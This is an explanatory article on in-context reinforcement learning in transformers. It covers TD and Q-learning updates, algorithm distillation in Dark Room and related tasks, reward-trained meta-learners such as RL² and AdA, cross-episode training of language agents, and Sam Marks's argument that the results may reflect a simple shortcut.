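# In-context reinforcement learning and temporal-difference updates in transformers

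## Reinforcement learning, transformers and learning without weight changes

In in-context reinforcement learning, a neural network gets better at a reward-based task even though its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, no longer change. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, and what it learns is stored in the weights. An in-context learner instead uses a record in its input of its past actions and the rewards that followed, and its choices improve as the record grows. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, can learn this way, but researchers disagree about what they compute when they do.

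*In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested a transformer with frozen weights in a small simulated world called Dark Room. The room is a grid of nine by nine squares, one of which is the goal. The agent starts each attempt in the centre and has 20 steps, and the goal stays in the same square from one attempt to the next. On each step the agent moves to a neighbouring square or stays put. It is given its own coordinates but not the goal's, and it receives a reward of 1 whenever it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. It can visit at most a quarter of the room in 20 steps, so even a perfect search can take four attempts.

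In a simplified run, the agent wanders for several attempts and collects no reward until it happens to cross the goal. On later attempts, it heads for that square from the first move. Only its input has changed, not its weights, so clearing the input would make it wander again.

### States, rewards and values

Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns a reward (a number) and a new state. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. In Dark Room the full state includes the goal's position, which the agent cannot see and has to get from memory.

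A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. An episode is one attempt at the task, from start to reset. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onward, usually with a discount on later ones:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 on the next step adds 1 to the return, and the same reward two steps after that adds 0.81.

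The value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. Values depend on the policy as well as the state, so a square three steps from the goal has a low value for an agent that moves at random and a high value for one that walks straight there. Policy evaluation means estimating the values for a fixed policy, and control means finding a policy with a high return. Evaluation helps with control because an agent can improve its current policy by favouring actions that lead to high-value states, then evaluate the new policy and repeat the process.

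### The temporal-difference update

The direct way to estimate a value is to wait until the episode ends, add up what came in, and move the estimate towards that sum. This is the Monte Carlo method. Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, makes its correction after a single step. The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning*, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, gives the simplest version, TD(0), as

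V(S) ← V(S) + α [R + γV(S′) − V(S)]

V(S) is the current estimate for the state the agent has just left, R is the reward it received on leaving, S′ is the state it arrived in, and α (alpha) is a step size between 0 and 1. The quantity in square brackets, the TD error, is the difference between the old prediction and a slightly better-informed one, made of one real reward plus the prediction from the next state.

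Suppose the agent in Dark Room moves from a square with an estimated value of 0.30 to one with an estimate of 0.60 and receives no reward. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the TD error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.24, and the first square's estimate rises by half of that, to 0.42. It rises without a reward because the discounted value of the second square is higher than the first square's old estimate. Reinforcement learning researchers call this use of one estimate to correct another bootstrapping. It also means that the effect of a reward spreads backward gradually. If all estimates start at zero, the first visit to the goal changes only the value of the square just before it, and the square before that changes only on a later pass.

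Sutton and Barto illustrate TD learning with a drive home. A driver leaving the highway expects the rest of the trip to take 15 minutes. Ten minutes later, the driver is stuck behind a slow truck and expects another 10. With elapsed minutes as the reward and no discount, the TD error is 10 + 10 − 15 = 5. A step size of one half therefore moves the estimate for the highway exit from 15 to 17.5 while the driver is still behind the truck. The trip from the exit ends up taking 23 minutes. A Monte Carlo update with the same step size would move the estimate to 19, but only after the driver gets home.

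So far each state has had its own entry in a table. Larger problems need a formula with adjustable weights, and the simplest is a weighted sum of features of the state: v(S) = w·φ(S), where φ(S) is a list of numbers that describes S. The TD update then becomes

w ← w + α [R + γ w·φ(S′) − w·φ(S)] φ(S)

This update is called a semi-gradient method because it follows only part of gradient descent, the standard method of changing weights in whatever direction most reduces an error. The weights appear twice inside the brackets, in the predictions for S and S′, but TD treats the second prediction as a fixed number. A full gradient step on the squared error replaces the last φ(S) with φ(S) − γφ(S′), which gives the residual gradient method. *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Blaser and colleagues, 2024) gives both forms. In the Dark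 Room example, TD raised the estimate for the first square from 0.30 to 0.42 and left its neighbour's at 0.60. The residual gradient method would raise the first estimate by the same amount but also lower the neighbour's to 0.492, pulling the better-informed estimate towards the worse one. TD avoids this and often learns faster, but it has weaker guarantees of converging. The difference is useful to researchers examining the inside of a trained network, because they can look for the different arithmetic each method uses.

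TD(0) only evaluates a policy. To choose actions, an agent can keep a separate estimate Q(S, A) for each action in each state and correct it with nearly the same error:

Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α [R + γ max Q(S′, A′) − Q(S, A)]

This is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. The maximum runs over the actions A′ available to the agent in the new state. Suppose the estimate is 0.30 for stepping left from the first square and 0.60 for the best action on the next square. The error is again 0.24. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest Q, with an occasional random move to keep exploring. Because the update uses the estimate for the best next action, whichever action the agent actually takes next, the estimates approach the values of the best policy even while the agent follows a worse one.

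Neither rule depends on where the estimates are stored. A programmer can keep them in a table or in a network's weights, but they could also be stored in the network's activations, the temporary numbers it computes for a particular input. A network could then update its estimates even when its weights are frozen.

### How past steps reach the present one

A transformer represents each item, or token, in its input sequence as a vector, which is a list of numbers. For an agent, the tokens hold its history. Laskin's team gave their transformer observations, actions and rewards in order. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026), which studies tasks in which the state doesn't change, combines each action and its reward into one token. The whole input is called the context.

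Attention is the operation that moves information from one position in the sequence to another. From the vector at each position the network computes three more, a query, a key and a value (no relation to the value function). It multiplies the query at the current position with the key at each earlier one to get a score, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted sum of the value vectors. For all positions at once, with D the length of the vectors, the formula is

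Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√D) V

The softmax turns scores into weights by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. If three past steps have scaled scores of 2, 0 and 0, the first gets about 79% of the weight and the others just under 11% each. A mask blocks attention to later positions so that the network cannot use future steps when it learns to predict an action.

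A layer consists of attention followed by a small network that processes each position separately. Both add their output to the vector at each position, and this running sum across layers is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a final step turns the vector at the current position into a probability for each action. The full computation from input to output is called a forward pass.

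A transformer could solve Dark Room in the following way. If the agent reached the goal two episodes ago, the query at the present step matches the key of that earlier step because that step contains a reward. The value vector carries the coordinates of the rewarded square, and attention adds them to the present step's residual stream. Later layers compare them with the agent's current coordinates and raise the probability of a move toward the goal. This mechanism is hypothetical, and a real network may work differently, but the information has to reach the present step by some similar route. When Laskin and colleagues shortened the context in one of their dark rooms, in-context improvement began to appear only once the context held about one full episode, and near-optimal learning required two to four episodes. Their attention maps also show weight on tokens from several episodes back, though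 such maps show only where a network gets its information, not how it uses it.

The transformer's behaviour changes even though its weights stay the same, because the weights fix only how it computes queries, keys and values. Which past steps it attends to depends on what those steps contain, so a fixed function of a growing history can act like a learner. Laskin and colleagues define an algorithm as a policy whose input is a history long enough to span learning. By that definition, Q-learning and a frozen transformer are the same type of object, since each takes in everything that has happened and outputs probabilities for the next action. I would caution that the definition is so broad that calling a trained transformer an algorithm conveys almost no information.

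 The open matter is which algorithm it is.

### Two loops of learning

In-context reinforcement learning involves two kinds of learning at different speeds, which *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls the outer and inner loops. The outer loop is pretraining, in which an optimiser changes the weights over a large number of tasks. The inner loop runs within one new task, where the weights stay fixed and only the context and the activations change. Laskin's team call these in-weights learning and in-context learning, respectively.

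The idea of learning without weight changes is older than transformers. In 2001 Sepp Hochreiter and two co-authors trained a recurrent network on a series of related prediction problems. A recurrent network reads its input step by step and carries a hidden state forward. At each step they also gave the network the correct answer to the previous step. After enough training, it got better at new problems while its weights stayed fixed, because it adapted through changes in its hidden state.

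Two groups carried this over to reinforcement learning in November 2016. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) fed the network its last action and the resulting reward instead of the correct answer. One of their tasks was a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers and unknown odds of paying out. They trained the network for 20,000 episodes of 100 pulls, with new odds in each episode, then froze its weights and tested it on 300 new machines. It lost less reward to bad pulls than two standard hand-designed methods, but more than the Gittins index, the best possible strategy for this problem. Without the reward among its inputs, the network performed at chance, so its improvement within a task depended on receiving the rewards. Wang's group describe the outcome as one reinforcement learning algorithm training a network whose activity implements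 a second, which can differ from the first in its learning rate and in how it explores.

The other group, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), described a "slow" learner in the weights and a "fast" one in the activations in *RL²*. They kept the hidden state from one episode to the next and cleared it only when the task changed, so the network could use what it had learned in the first episode during the second. In small mazes, the average path to the target fell from 52.4 steps in the first episode to 39.1 in the second. As the survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, nobody has to program exploration into such a system. Training favors a high total reward over several episodes of the same task, and a network that identifies the task early collects more reward in the time that remains.

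Moeini and colleagues credit Laskin's group with coining the term "in-context reinforcement learning" in its 2022 work on Dark Room. The term links this research to in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Laskin's group also introduced a new training method, algorithm distillation, in which a transformer learns by imitating records of other agents as they learn. "In-context reinforcement learning" has since become slightly ambiguous, because many authors use it both for an agent's improvement with a longer context and for a hypothesis about the cause. The two are worth separating because anyone can measure the improvement, while establishing its cause takes further evidence.

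### What the network computes, and for which reward

In *Beyond Linear Attention*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask the first open question, which is what reinforcement learning process the fixed network carries out when it uses its context to adapt. This assumes that there is such a process, which not everyone accepts.

The most literal account is that the forward pass runs a reinforcement learning algorithm such as TD learning, with value estimates held in the activations and corrected from layer to layer. Its supporters can point to constructed and trained transformers, and to evidence from a language model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) found signals resembling TD errors inside Llama 3 70B. A more deflationary account is that the network identifies the training task most like the new one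 and acts as it would have in that task. A Bayesian account is that the network starts from the mix of tasks in its training, updates the probability of each as evidence comes in, and acts on the result, perhaps by sampling one hypothesis and treating it as true. A fourth account is that the network computes partial answers while it reads the context and keeps them in its activations, so that at decision time it only has to look them up and combine them.

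These accounts overlap. Recognising a familiar task is a crude form of Bayesian inference, and a stored value estimate is a partial answer. In Dark Room, all four predict that the agent will return to a square where it once found a reward. Their predictions differ about unfamiliar tasks, the errors an agent makes along the way, and what researchers will find when they read or alter the activations.

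In the recurrent networks of 2016, the reward was part of the input and also drove the changes to the weights. In algorithm distillation, it is only part of the input. The transformer is trained to predict another agent's next action, and the rewards are numbers in the history it reads. In both cases, once the weights are frozen, the reward in the context is the only reward that can still affect what the agent does, but this doesn't mean that the agent acts to increase it.

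Three networks could behave identically in Dark Room, where the goal square gives a reward of 1, but differently if the square gave −1. A network that takes its objective from the context should find the square once and then avoid it. A network whose pretraining fixed an objective in the weights, such as reaching whichever square gives an unusual signal, would keep returning and collect the penalty each time. A third network might have no objective of its own and only continue the history in the way its training records make likely, so its behaviour would depend on whether those records contained penalties.

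## Training a transformer to improve from one episode to the next

There are two main ways to train a network to learn in context, which Moeini and colleagues call supervised and reinforcement pretraining. In supervised pretraining, the network learns to imitate another agent from records made while that agent was still learning. In reinforcement pretraining, it is rewarded for its total score over several attempts at the same task. Both methods have produced agents that improve by trial and error on tasks that were not in their training. These agents are the best behavioural evidence that a transformer can learn a learning algorithm rather than a fixed policy.

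### Algorithm distillation

Distillation means training one model to reproduce the behaviour of another. Before 2022, researchers who applied it to reinforcement learning mostly copied agents that had finished learning. Gato, a DeepMind model that imitated experts at many tasks, needed an expert demonstration in its prompt to take on a new task, and it didn't improve through trial and error. Laskin and colleagues suspected that the training data was the cause, because an expert's records contain no learning to imitate. Other models trained on the records of agents that were still learning, but their contexts were too short to show any progress. On Atari games, which can last thousands of steps, the Decision Transformer saw only 10 to 17 steps at a time.

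Algorithm distillation instead copies whole learning histories. To collect one, researchers pick a task at random, such as a Dark Room with the goal in a certain square, and train an ordinary reinforcement learning agent on it from scratch. They save every observation, action and reward in order, from the first random moves until the agent has mastered the task. Then they start again with a new agent and another task. They collected 2,000 histories for the Dark Room tasks.

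Next they train the transformer. They cut a slice out of one history, long enough to cover several episodes, and have the network predict each action from everything that came before it. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

L(θ) = − Σₙ Σₜ log P_θ(aₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ | hₜ₋₁⁽ⁿ⁾, oₜ⁽ⁿ⁾)

In this formula, θ is the transformer's weights, n is the task number, t is the step number, a is the action the source agent took, o is the observation it had just received, and h is the history up to the previous step. A step adds 0.69 to the loss if the network gives the recorded action a probability of 0.5, but only 0.11 if the probability is 0.9. Rewards enter the formula only as part of h, so the loss does not credit the network for obtaining them.

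Finally, they freeze the weights and give the transformer a new task and an empty context. The transformer outputs a probability for each action, and the program samples an action from these probabilities and carries it out. The action, the reward and the new observation are added to the context, and once the context is full, the oldest steps drop out. The transformer has no demonstration to imitate, so any improvement has to come from its own attempts.

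Learning to predict actions can teach a network to improve because the agent it has to predict improves from one episode to the next. Suppose a source agent steps toward the goal on 40% of its moves in one episode, 50% in the next and 60% in the third. In the third episode, a network that copied the average behaviour in its context would give such a step a probability of 45%, and its loss would average about 0.72 per move. A network that gave it 60% would average 0.67. To reach the lower loss, the network has to estimate from the context how good the agent is at that point and predict what a slightly better version of it would do. At test time, the context contains the transformer's own behaviour. If the transformer predicts slightly better actions than those in the context, and the program acts on that prediction, the context improves and the next prediction is better again.

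The difference in loss is small even in this invented case, and real histories usually change more slowly. In one of the experiments, each source agent practised for 2,000 episodes, so a slice of a few episodes shows very little progress. Sam Marks, an early critic of the method, has argued that a simpler rule could explain the results. Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026) show in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* that the loss is lowest when the network's action probabilities equal the source algorithm's, averaged over the possible tasks, with each task weighted by its probability given the history so far. A network that reached this minimum would therefore reproduce the source's way of learning, including its flaws.

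### What the distilled transformers learned to do

Laskin's team chose tasks in which the agent can't observe its goal and has to infer it from the rewards. The transformer was tiny by today's standards, with four layers and vectors of 64 numbers. The team compared it with three alternatives. Expert distillation used the same network and long contexts, but trained only on records from agents that had finished learning. The source algorithm started from scratch on each test task. RL², the reward-trained recurrent network from 2016, trained for a billion steps and served as a rough upper bound.

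The simplest test was a bandit with 10 arms and 100 pulls. The source algorithm was UCB (upper confidence bound), which picks the arm with the highest sum of estimated reward and a bonus that is larger for arms it has tried less often. The rewards favoured odd-numbered arms 95% of the time during training and even-numbered arms 95% of the time at test, so a network that had only learned to prefer odd arms would do badly. Algorithm distillation and RL² both learned bandits like those in training, but only algorithm distillation coped with the reversed ones, where it did nearly as well as UCB. Expert distillation did poorly on both, although it beat random guessing on bandits like those in training. Algorithm distillation's result on the reversed bandits is good evidence that it hadn't just memorized which arms gave high rewards, but the change was fairly mild, since the number of arms, the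 number of pulls and the kind of reward stayed the same.

In the dark rooms, the agent also has to move, so it must connect a reward with the steps that led to it. A hard version of Dark Room enlarges the room to 17 by 17 squares and rewards the agent only once, for reaching the goal, so most rewards in the history are zero. Label smoothing, which keeps a network's predictions from becoming overconfident, improved learning in the hard version.

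Dark Key-to-Door is the better test of generalization. The agent starts on a random square of a nine-by-nine room and has 50 steps to find an invisible key and then an invisible door, each worth a reward of 1. Any square can hold either object, so there are 81 × 81 = 6,561 possible tasks, and fewer than 2,000 of them appeared in training. In the last environment, Watermaze, the agent moves through a three-dimensional arena and sees only small colour images. It has 50 steps to find a hidden platform that can be anywhere, so the number of possible goals is unlimited. The team collected 4,000 histories for it.

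"In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation" trained five transformers per environment and tested each on 20 tasks, for 1,000 episodes in the dark rooms and 160 in Watermaze. Algorithm distillation improved in context in every environment. It matched RL²'s final performance in the dark rooms and came within 13% of it in Watermaze. Expert distillation mostly stayed flat or got worse. Its training records contained only agents that already knew where to go, whereas a new task requires exploration at first. Expert distillation did improve slightly in Dark Key-to-Door, apparently because a random start sometimes put the agent next to the key. The two methods shared an architecture and a context length, so the difference must come from the learning shown in algorithm distillation's training records.

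Another experiment in Dark Room comes closest to showing an improvement step. The team filled the context in advance with a source agent's behaviour on the test task, taken from different points in its training, from nearly random to nearly expert. Expert distillation roughly matched the level of the behaviour in its context. Algorithm distillation kept improving until it was close to optimal, and it got there sooner when the starting behaviour was better. A network that only continued the average behaviour in its context would not have improved.

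Transformers learned to improve across episodes only when their context spanned a few episodes and they were trained on many tasks. With a shorter context, the agent begins each episode with little or no record of the last one. In Dark Key-to-Door, transformers trained on 1, 9 or 18 tasks showed no in-context learning on new tasks. Those trained on 37 to 151 tasks improved somewhat over 300 episodes, and the best results came from 1,212 and 2,424 tasks. With only a few tasks, a network can presumably lower its loss by memorizing where the rewards are, which doesn't help in a new room.

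### Learning faster than the source

Laskin and colleagues also found that the transformer learned in far fewer steps than the algorithm it had copied. Part of the reason is that the source algorithm in the dark rooms, A3C, runs many copies of an agent in parallel and pools what they learn. The team used 100 copies and saved each one's history separately. In any single history the agent seems to learn very quickly, because the other 99 contribute experience that the history leaves out. The transformer learns to improve at that pace, and at test time it does so with only its own experience.

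To see whether the effect depended on parallel copies, the team trained A3C with a single copy of the agent on 2,048 Dark Key-to-Door tasks, for 2,000 episodes each. They kept only every tenth episode, which left histories of 200 episodes that made the agent appear to improve ten times as fast. The transformer trained on these histories again learned much faster than A3C.

The transformer improves faster than A3C, the source algorithm, because of how the researchers prepared the data, so it didn't have to discover a better update rule. It does have to learn from a tenth of the experience, and prior knowledge probably makes this possible. A3C starts each run with no knowledge of dark rooms, while the transformer was trained on about 2,000 of them, all with one key and one door. A3C finished slightly higher, although it needed a separate set of weights for every task.

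Other researchers have confirmed that the choice of training histories matters a great deal. Moeini and colleagues describe 2023 work by Kirsch and others in which the rate of improvement in the training histories directly influenced how fast the trained agent improved at test time. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of tasks that change while the agent is learning them, calls the distribution of histories the critical design variable. Histories from weak or noisy agents may look more like what a deployed system will face, but they can leave it unclear what the network should learn. Some researchers create artificial histories instead, for example by adding noise to a competent agent's actions and gradually reducing it.

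The main practical obstacle is that most interesting tasks have episodes too long for several to fit in the context. Attention compares every position with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the context length. Ma and colleagues add a second transformer that compresses older steps into a fixed number of vectors. They tested it on a bandit task with 50 pulls, then a stretch of random actions with no reward, then 50 more pulls on the same arms. Ordinary algorithm distillation with an equally short context lost the information from the first 50 pulls and had to explore again. A long-context version performed well with 50 steps of interruption, the length it had trained on, but much worse with 100 and 200. The model with compressed memory still matched UCB at both of those lengths. It also earned more reward than ordinary algorithm distillation in Darkroom and Dark Key-to-Door,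 and generally matched or beat it on simulated robot-arm tasks.

The Decision-Pretrained Transformer learns to predict the best action rather than copy the moves a learner actually made. In Ma and colleagues' Dark Key-to-Door test, it scored higher than either version of algorithm distillation, but training it requires the optimal actions, which nobody knows for most tasks. *Vintix II* (2026) is a recent attempt to scale it up.

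### Training on reward over several episodes

The reward-based method is older. Duan and colleagues used it in RL², which they trained on its total reward over several episodes of the same task. On bandit problems with 10 arms and 100 pulls, RL² collected an average reward of 83.5, against 82.8 for an approximation of the Gittins index, the classic solution to this kind of problem. With 50 arms and 500 pulls it fell behind, 438.9 to 463.7. To test whether the network or its training was at fault, they trained the same network to imitate records of the Gittins index at work, and it performed as well as the index. The network was therefore capable of the better strategy, but training on reward had not produced it. The test was also an early success for imitation, six years before algorithm distillation.

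DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) scaled up the reward-based method in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. The team trained an agent called AdA in a simulated 3D world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Tasks differ in the layout, the goal and the rules for what happens when objects touch, and the agent often can't see the rules. In one hand-designed task, it has to find out which objects combine into something useful, and a wrong pair disappears. The main single-agent version had 353 million parameters and trained for 100 billion steps on tasks from a pool of 25 billion. An automatic curriculum picked tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for it. During training, AdA had one to six episodes on each task.

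AdA improved with more episodes on over 80% of 1,000 test tasks outside the training set, and it continued to improve when the team allowed 13 episodes, more than twice the training maximum. The team also compared it with human players on 30 hand-designed tasks. Both improved over a handful of attempts, and AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as the players', though the players reported lag that may have held them back. AdA failed some tasks that people solved, including one that requires using one object as a tool to move another. That situation is extremely rare in the training world, which suggests that AdA's ability to adapt still depends on having practised something similar.

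A recurrent network without attention failed to adapt in this world, but adding attention recovered most of the transformer's performance. Larger models and longer memories helped most when the agent had many episodes to work with. Enlarging the pool of training tasks from 200 million to 25 billion also raised scores, especially for the larger model. Moeini and colleagues suspect that the early recurrent agents mostly identified the nearest training task and acted accordingly. They consider it an open problem why newer systems generalize better.

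*AMAGO* (Grigsby, Fan and Zhu, 2023) made the method practical outside a large company. Its agent learns from stored experience and uses a single transformer both to choose actions and to estimate values. It trains with several discount factors at once and normally uses one of at least 0.999 to choose actions, so that rewards hundreds of steps away still count. In a test that required the agent to recall the first step of an episode at the last one, it succeeded with episodes of up to 10,000 steps, the longest that fit in the hardware's memory.

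*AMAGO* also compares the two kinds of training directly on a version of Dark Key-to-Door. Its agent adapted within the first 500 steps, while a reproduction of algorithm distillation took several thousand steps longer to level off. The paper attributes the difference to the objective. Training on reward lets the designer choose how soon the agent has to perform well, whereas a distilled agent adapts at the pace it learned from its dataset. The comparison covers one small environment, and a more heavily thinned dataset might have narrowed the gap. Work on non-language agents continues along these lines. *METTA* (2026), for example, trains an agent on whole series of episodes, with one memory for the current episode and another that carries information between episodes.

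### Language agents trained across episodes

Since late 2025, the most capable learners of this type have been language models, which read the task as text, write out their reasoning, and start with broad general knowledge. Ordinary reinforcement learning already improves their performance on games and web tasks, but it treats each episode separately, so it doesn't reward a failed attempt for uncovering information that would help in the next one.

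Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, changed this by giving each action credit for what happens in later episodes. If g is the discounted return within an episode and Γ a second discount that applies between episodes, an action at step t of episode n gets the credit

Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ + Γ g₀⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ + Γ² g₀⁽ⁿ⁺²⁾ + …

The sum stops at the last episode allowed, or earlier if the agent solves the task. Suppose a cautious strategy solves a puzzle 40% of the time and reveals nothing, while an exploratory strategy solves it only 20% of the time but raises the chance of success on the second attempt to 90%. The cautious strategy is better over one episode. Over two episodes with Γ = 0.6, ignoring the discount within episodes, the exploratory strategy is better. Its expected return is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 ≈ 0.63, compared with 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 ≈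 0.54 for the cautious strategy.

The team trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with three episodes per task. After each failure, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong, which goes into the context for the next attempt. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts, next to the best result from single-episode training on the same number of episodes per update. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle, and Webshop simulates online shopping.

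| Task | Training | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Across episodes | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| Sokoban | Single episodes | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| MineSweeper | Across episodes | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| MineSweeper | Single episodes | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| Webshop | Across episodes | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |
| Webshop | Single episodes | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |

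In MineSweeper and Webshop, the agent trained across episodes starts lower than the agent trained on single episodes and ends well ahead, as one would expect if it spends its first attempt exploring. However, success within three attempts goes up for any agent that varies what it does. Single-episode training made the agents more repetitive, so some of the gap may come from variety rather than learning from mistakes. Removing the agent's written reflections and keeping only the raw record of earlier attempts reduced success on Sokoban from 55.9% to 34.8%. Keeping only the reflections worked slightly better than keeping both. The agent therefore carries mostly written advice from one episode to the next, whereas a distilled transformer reads bare actions and rewards.

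The training also transferred to some new kinds of task. In a text-based household simulation, the team trained agents on four types of chore and tested them on two others. The agent trained across episodes solved 81.0% of one new type and 50.2% of the other, while the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning solved 58.1% and 36.0%.

In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a more severe test of transfer, using two games that were new to the models: a maze and the code-breaking game Mastermind. They trained Qwen3 models on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack, with three episodes per task and a reward equal to the number of successes. They didn't ask for reflections or add any memory beyond the context. In the third episode, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 55% of the mazes,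 compared with 45% after single-episode training and 22% with no extra training. In Mastermind, it scored 59%, compared with 21% after single-episode training and 27% with no extra training.

The Mastermind result is stronger evidence for training across episodes than the maze result. Familiarity with similar puzzles can't explain the gain in Mastermind, because the model trained on single episodes had also practised Wordle, which likewise gives feedback on guesses at a hidden sequence, and it ended up below the untrained model. In the maze, after failing once, the model trained across episodes visited an average of 4.69 new squares in its second attempt, compared with 4.11 for the single-episode model and 1.64 for the untrained one. Most of the extra exploration therefore came from ordinary reinforcement learning.

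Larger models improved more from one episode to the next. As model size increased from 4 to 14 billion parameters, third-episode success rose the most and first-episode success hardly changed. The 14-billion-parameter model matched GPT-5.2, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on the two test games. When comparing model sizes, Lin and colleagues reported the version of each model with the best third-episode score, which inflates the results somewhat. They had to stop at three episodes because the models could read only about 32,000 tokens.

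Several projects from 2026 train how an agent learns from one episode to the next. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026), a search agent writes a reflection after each attempt at a question and uses it in the next, for an average relative improvement of 9.2% to 19.3% over strong baselines. After training, it no longer receives true rewards, so it has to improve using its own judgement. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) trains a model to write such reflections for an agent. The trained model helped on types of task it hadn't seen before, and performance kept rising after the fourth round of reflection, the last one its training data covered. *Meta-TTL* (2026) rewrites the agent's instructions after each episode. Its outer loop searches for a better prompt for doing the rewriting, so what it learns is stored as text.

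A deployed agent can adapt through its context or through the older method of updating its weights. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares the two under the same conditions. Its findings suggest that reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards can improve how agents use the experience they have kept, which is a reason to develop both methods together.

### Copying a learner or scoring well

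Algorithm distillation trains the network to reproduce the source agent's actions, whereas reward-based training trains it to increase reward. If the source agent kept wandering for 200 episodes after it had found the goal, the network with the lowest distillation loss would do the same. In reward-based training, that wandering would reduce the total reward, so the updates would make it less likely. The designer sets the score and the number of episodes but doesn't specify how the network should improve from one episode to the next.

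Each approach has drawbacks that the other avoids. Imitation works from stored records, so the transformer doesn't need to interact with the environment during training, and it uses the same kind of loss as language models. But somebody first has to train hundreds or thousands of separate agents. Reward-based training needs no teacher, but it is often unstable with transformers, and the episodes on a task have to run one after another because each depends on the last. Running them in sequence roughly doubled the training time for Jiang and colleagues.

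Some systems combine imitation with reinforcement learning. AdA spent its first four billion steps partly imitating a smaller agent that had learned from reward. AMAGO's loss includes an imitation term for actions that AMAGO estimates to be better than average.

The kind of training affects what these networks might be computing. With a distilled transformer, researchers at least know which algorithm produced the records and can check whether the transformer makes the same choices. A network trained on reward has no source algorithm to compare it with, and could use any mixture of memory, guesswork and search that scores well. A distilled transformer is also linked less directly to reward, because it picks up any tendency to seek reward by imitating the source agents. Neither kind of training checks how the network arrives at its actions, so a method that takes less computation would do just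 as well if it produced the same predictions or the same score.

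## The view that these learners follow a shortcut

Soon after Laskin and colleagues published their results in 2022, Sam Marks argued that the experiments did not show a transformer running a general reinforcement learning algorithm. He wrote that the tasks within each environment were nearly identical and very easy, so a much simpler rule could account for the improvement.

Dark Room has 81 tasks, which differ only in which of the 81 squares is the goal. An agent that has collected one reward therefore knows everything that sets its task apart from the other 80. It doesn't need to plan, estimate values or balance exploration against exploitation. It can follow a fixed rule: go to the square where a rewarded episode in the context ended, or wander if there is no such episode. Repeating the moves of the rewarded episode would also work, because every episode starts in the centre.

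An agent with this rule would jump from ignorance to near-perfect play as soon as it found the goal. The published learning curves rise gradually, but they average 100 runs, and sudden jumps at different times average out to a gradual slope. Marks also expected the network to have learned some refinements. It might play badly when its context looks like a beginner's work, because the source agents played badly as beginners, and it might try another part of the room after an unsuccessful episode. The first refinement could explain why the transformer improved faster when Laskin's team filled its context with more skilful play.

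Expert distillation used the same network on the same easy tasks and mostly failed to improve. This comparison can't decide between Marks's account and the rival one, because both predict the failure. Marks attributed it to the training records. An expert reaches the goal in every episode, so the rewards in its records hardly vary, and a network trained on them can't learn to change its behaviour when a reward is missing. Marks guessed that such a network picks a goal square it knows from training and keeps walking there, whether or not it gets a reward. Algorithm distillation's records include failures, and its exploration may be little more than an imitation of an incompetent beginner.

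Marks also pointed to the short context. A standard reinforcement learning agent can accumulate evidence in its weights over thousands of episodes, but a transformer loses each episode when it drops out of the context. A few episodes are enough if a single success reveals the answer, as in Laskin's dark rooms, but not in a large environment with random outcomes. Telling an action that works 60% of the time from one that works 50% of the time takes hundreds of tries, and the agent would lose the early ones before it finished. Marks therefore expected abilities learned in context to remain negligible compared with those learned in the weights. Longer contexts and compressed memories have since weakened this argument, but they don't rule out the shortcut.

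### A bandit, a key and a maze

Laskin's team had also tested algorithm distillation on three tasks that don't fit the simplest version of Marks's rule.

In the bandit task, the better arms were mostly odd-numbered in training and mostly even-numbered at test. A shortcut such as "pull the arm that gave a reward" still works after this reversal because it applies to any arm. But poor arms also give rewards now and then, so an agent that stuck with the first rewarded arm would do badly, whereas the distilled transformer did nearly as well as UCB, the algorithm it had copied. A rule that compares the average rewards in the context, chooses the best arm and occasionally tries another would work, but this is already a simple bandit algorithm, so calling it a shortcut explains little.

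The source algorithm may also explain much of the bandit result. UCB has no built-in preference for odd arms, so a network that developed one would predict UCB's choices less accurately. RL², which trains on reward, could get more reward during training by preferring odd arms, and it did much worse after the reversal. Replacing its recurrent network with a transformer generally didn't help. Bandits also have no changing states, so the experiment doesn't test whether a network can trace a reward back through a series of actions.

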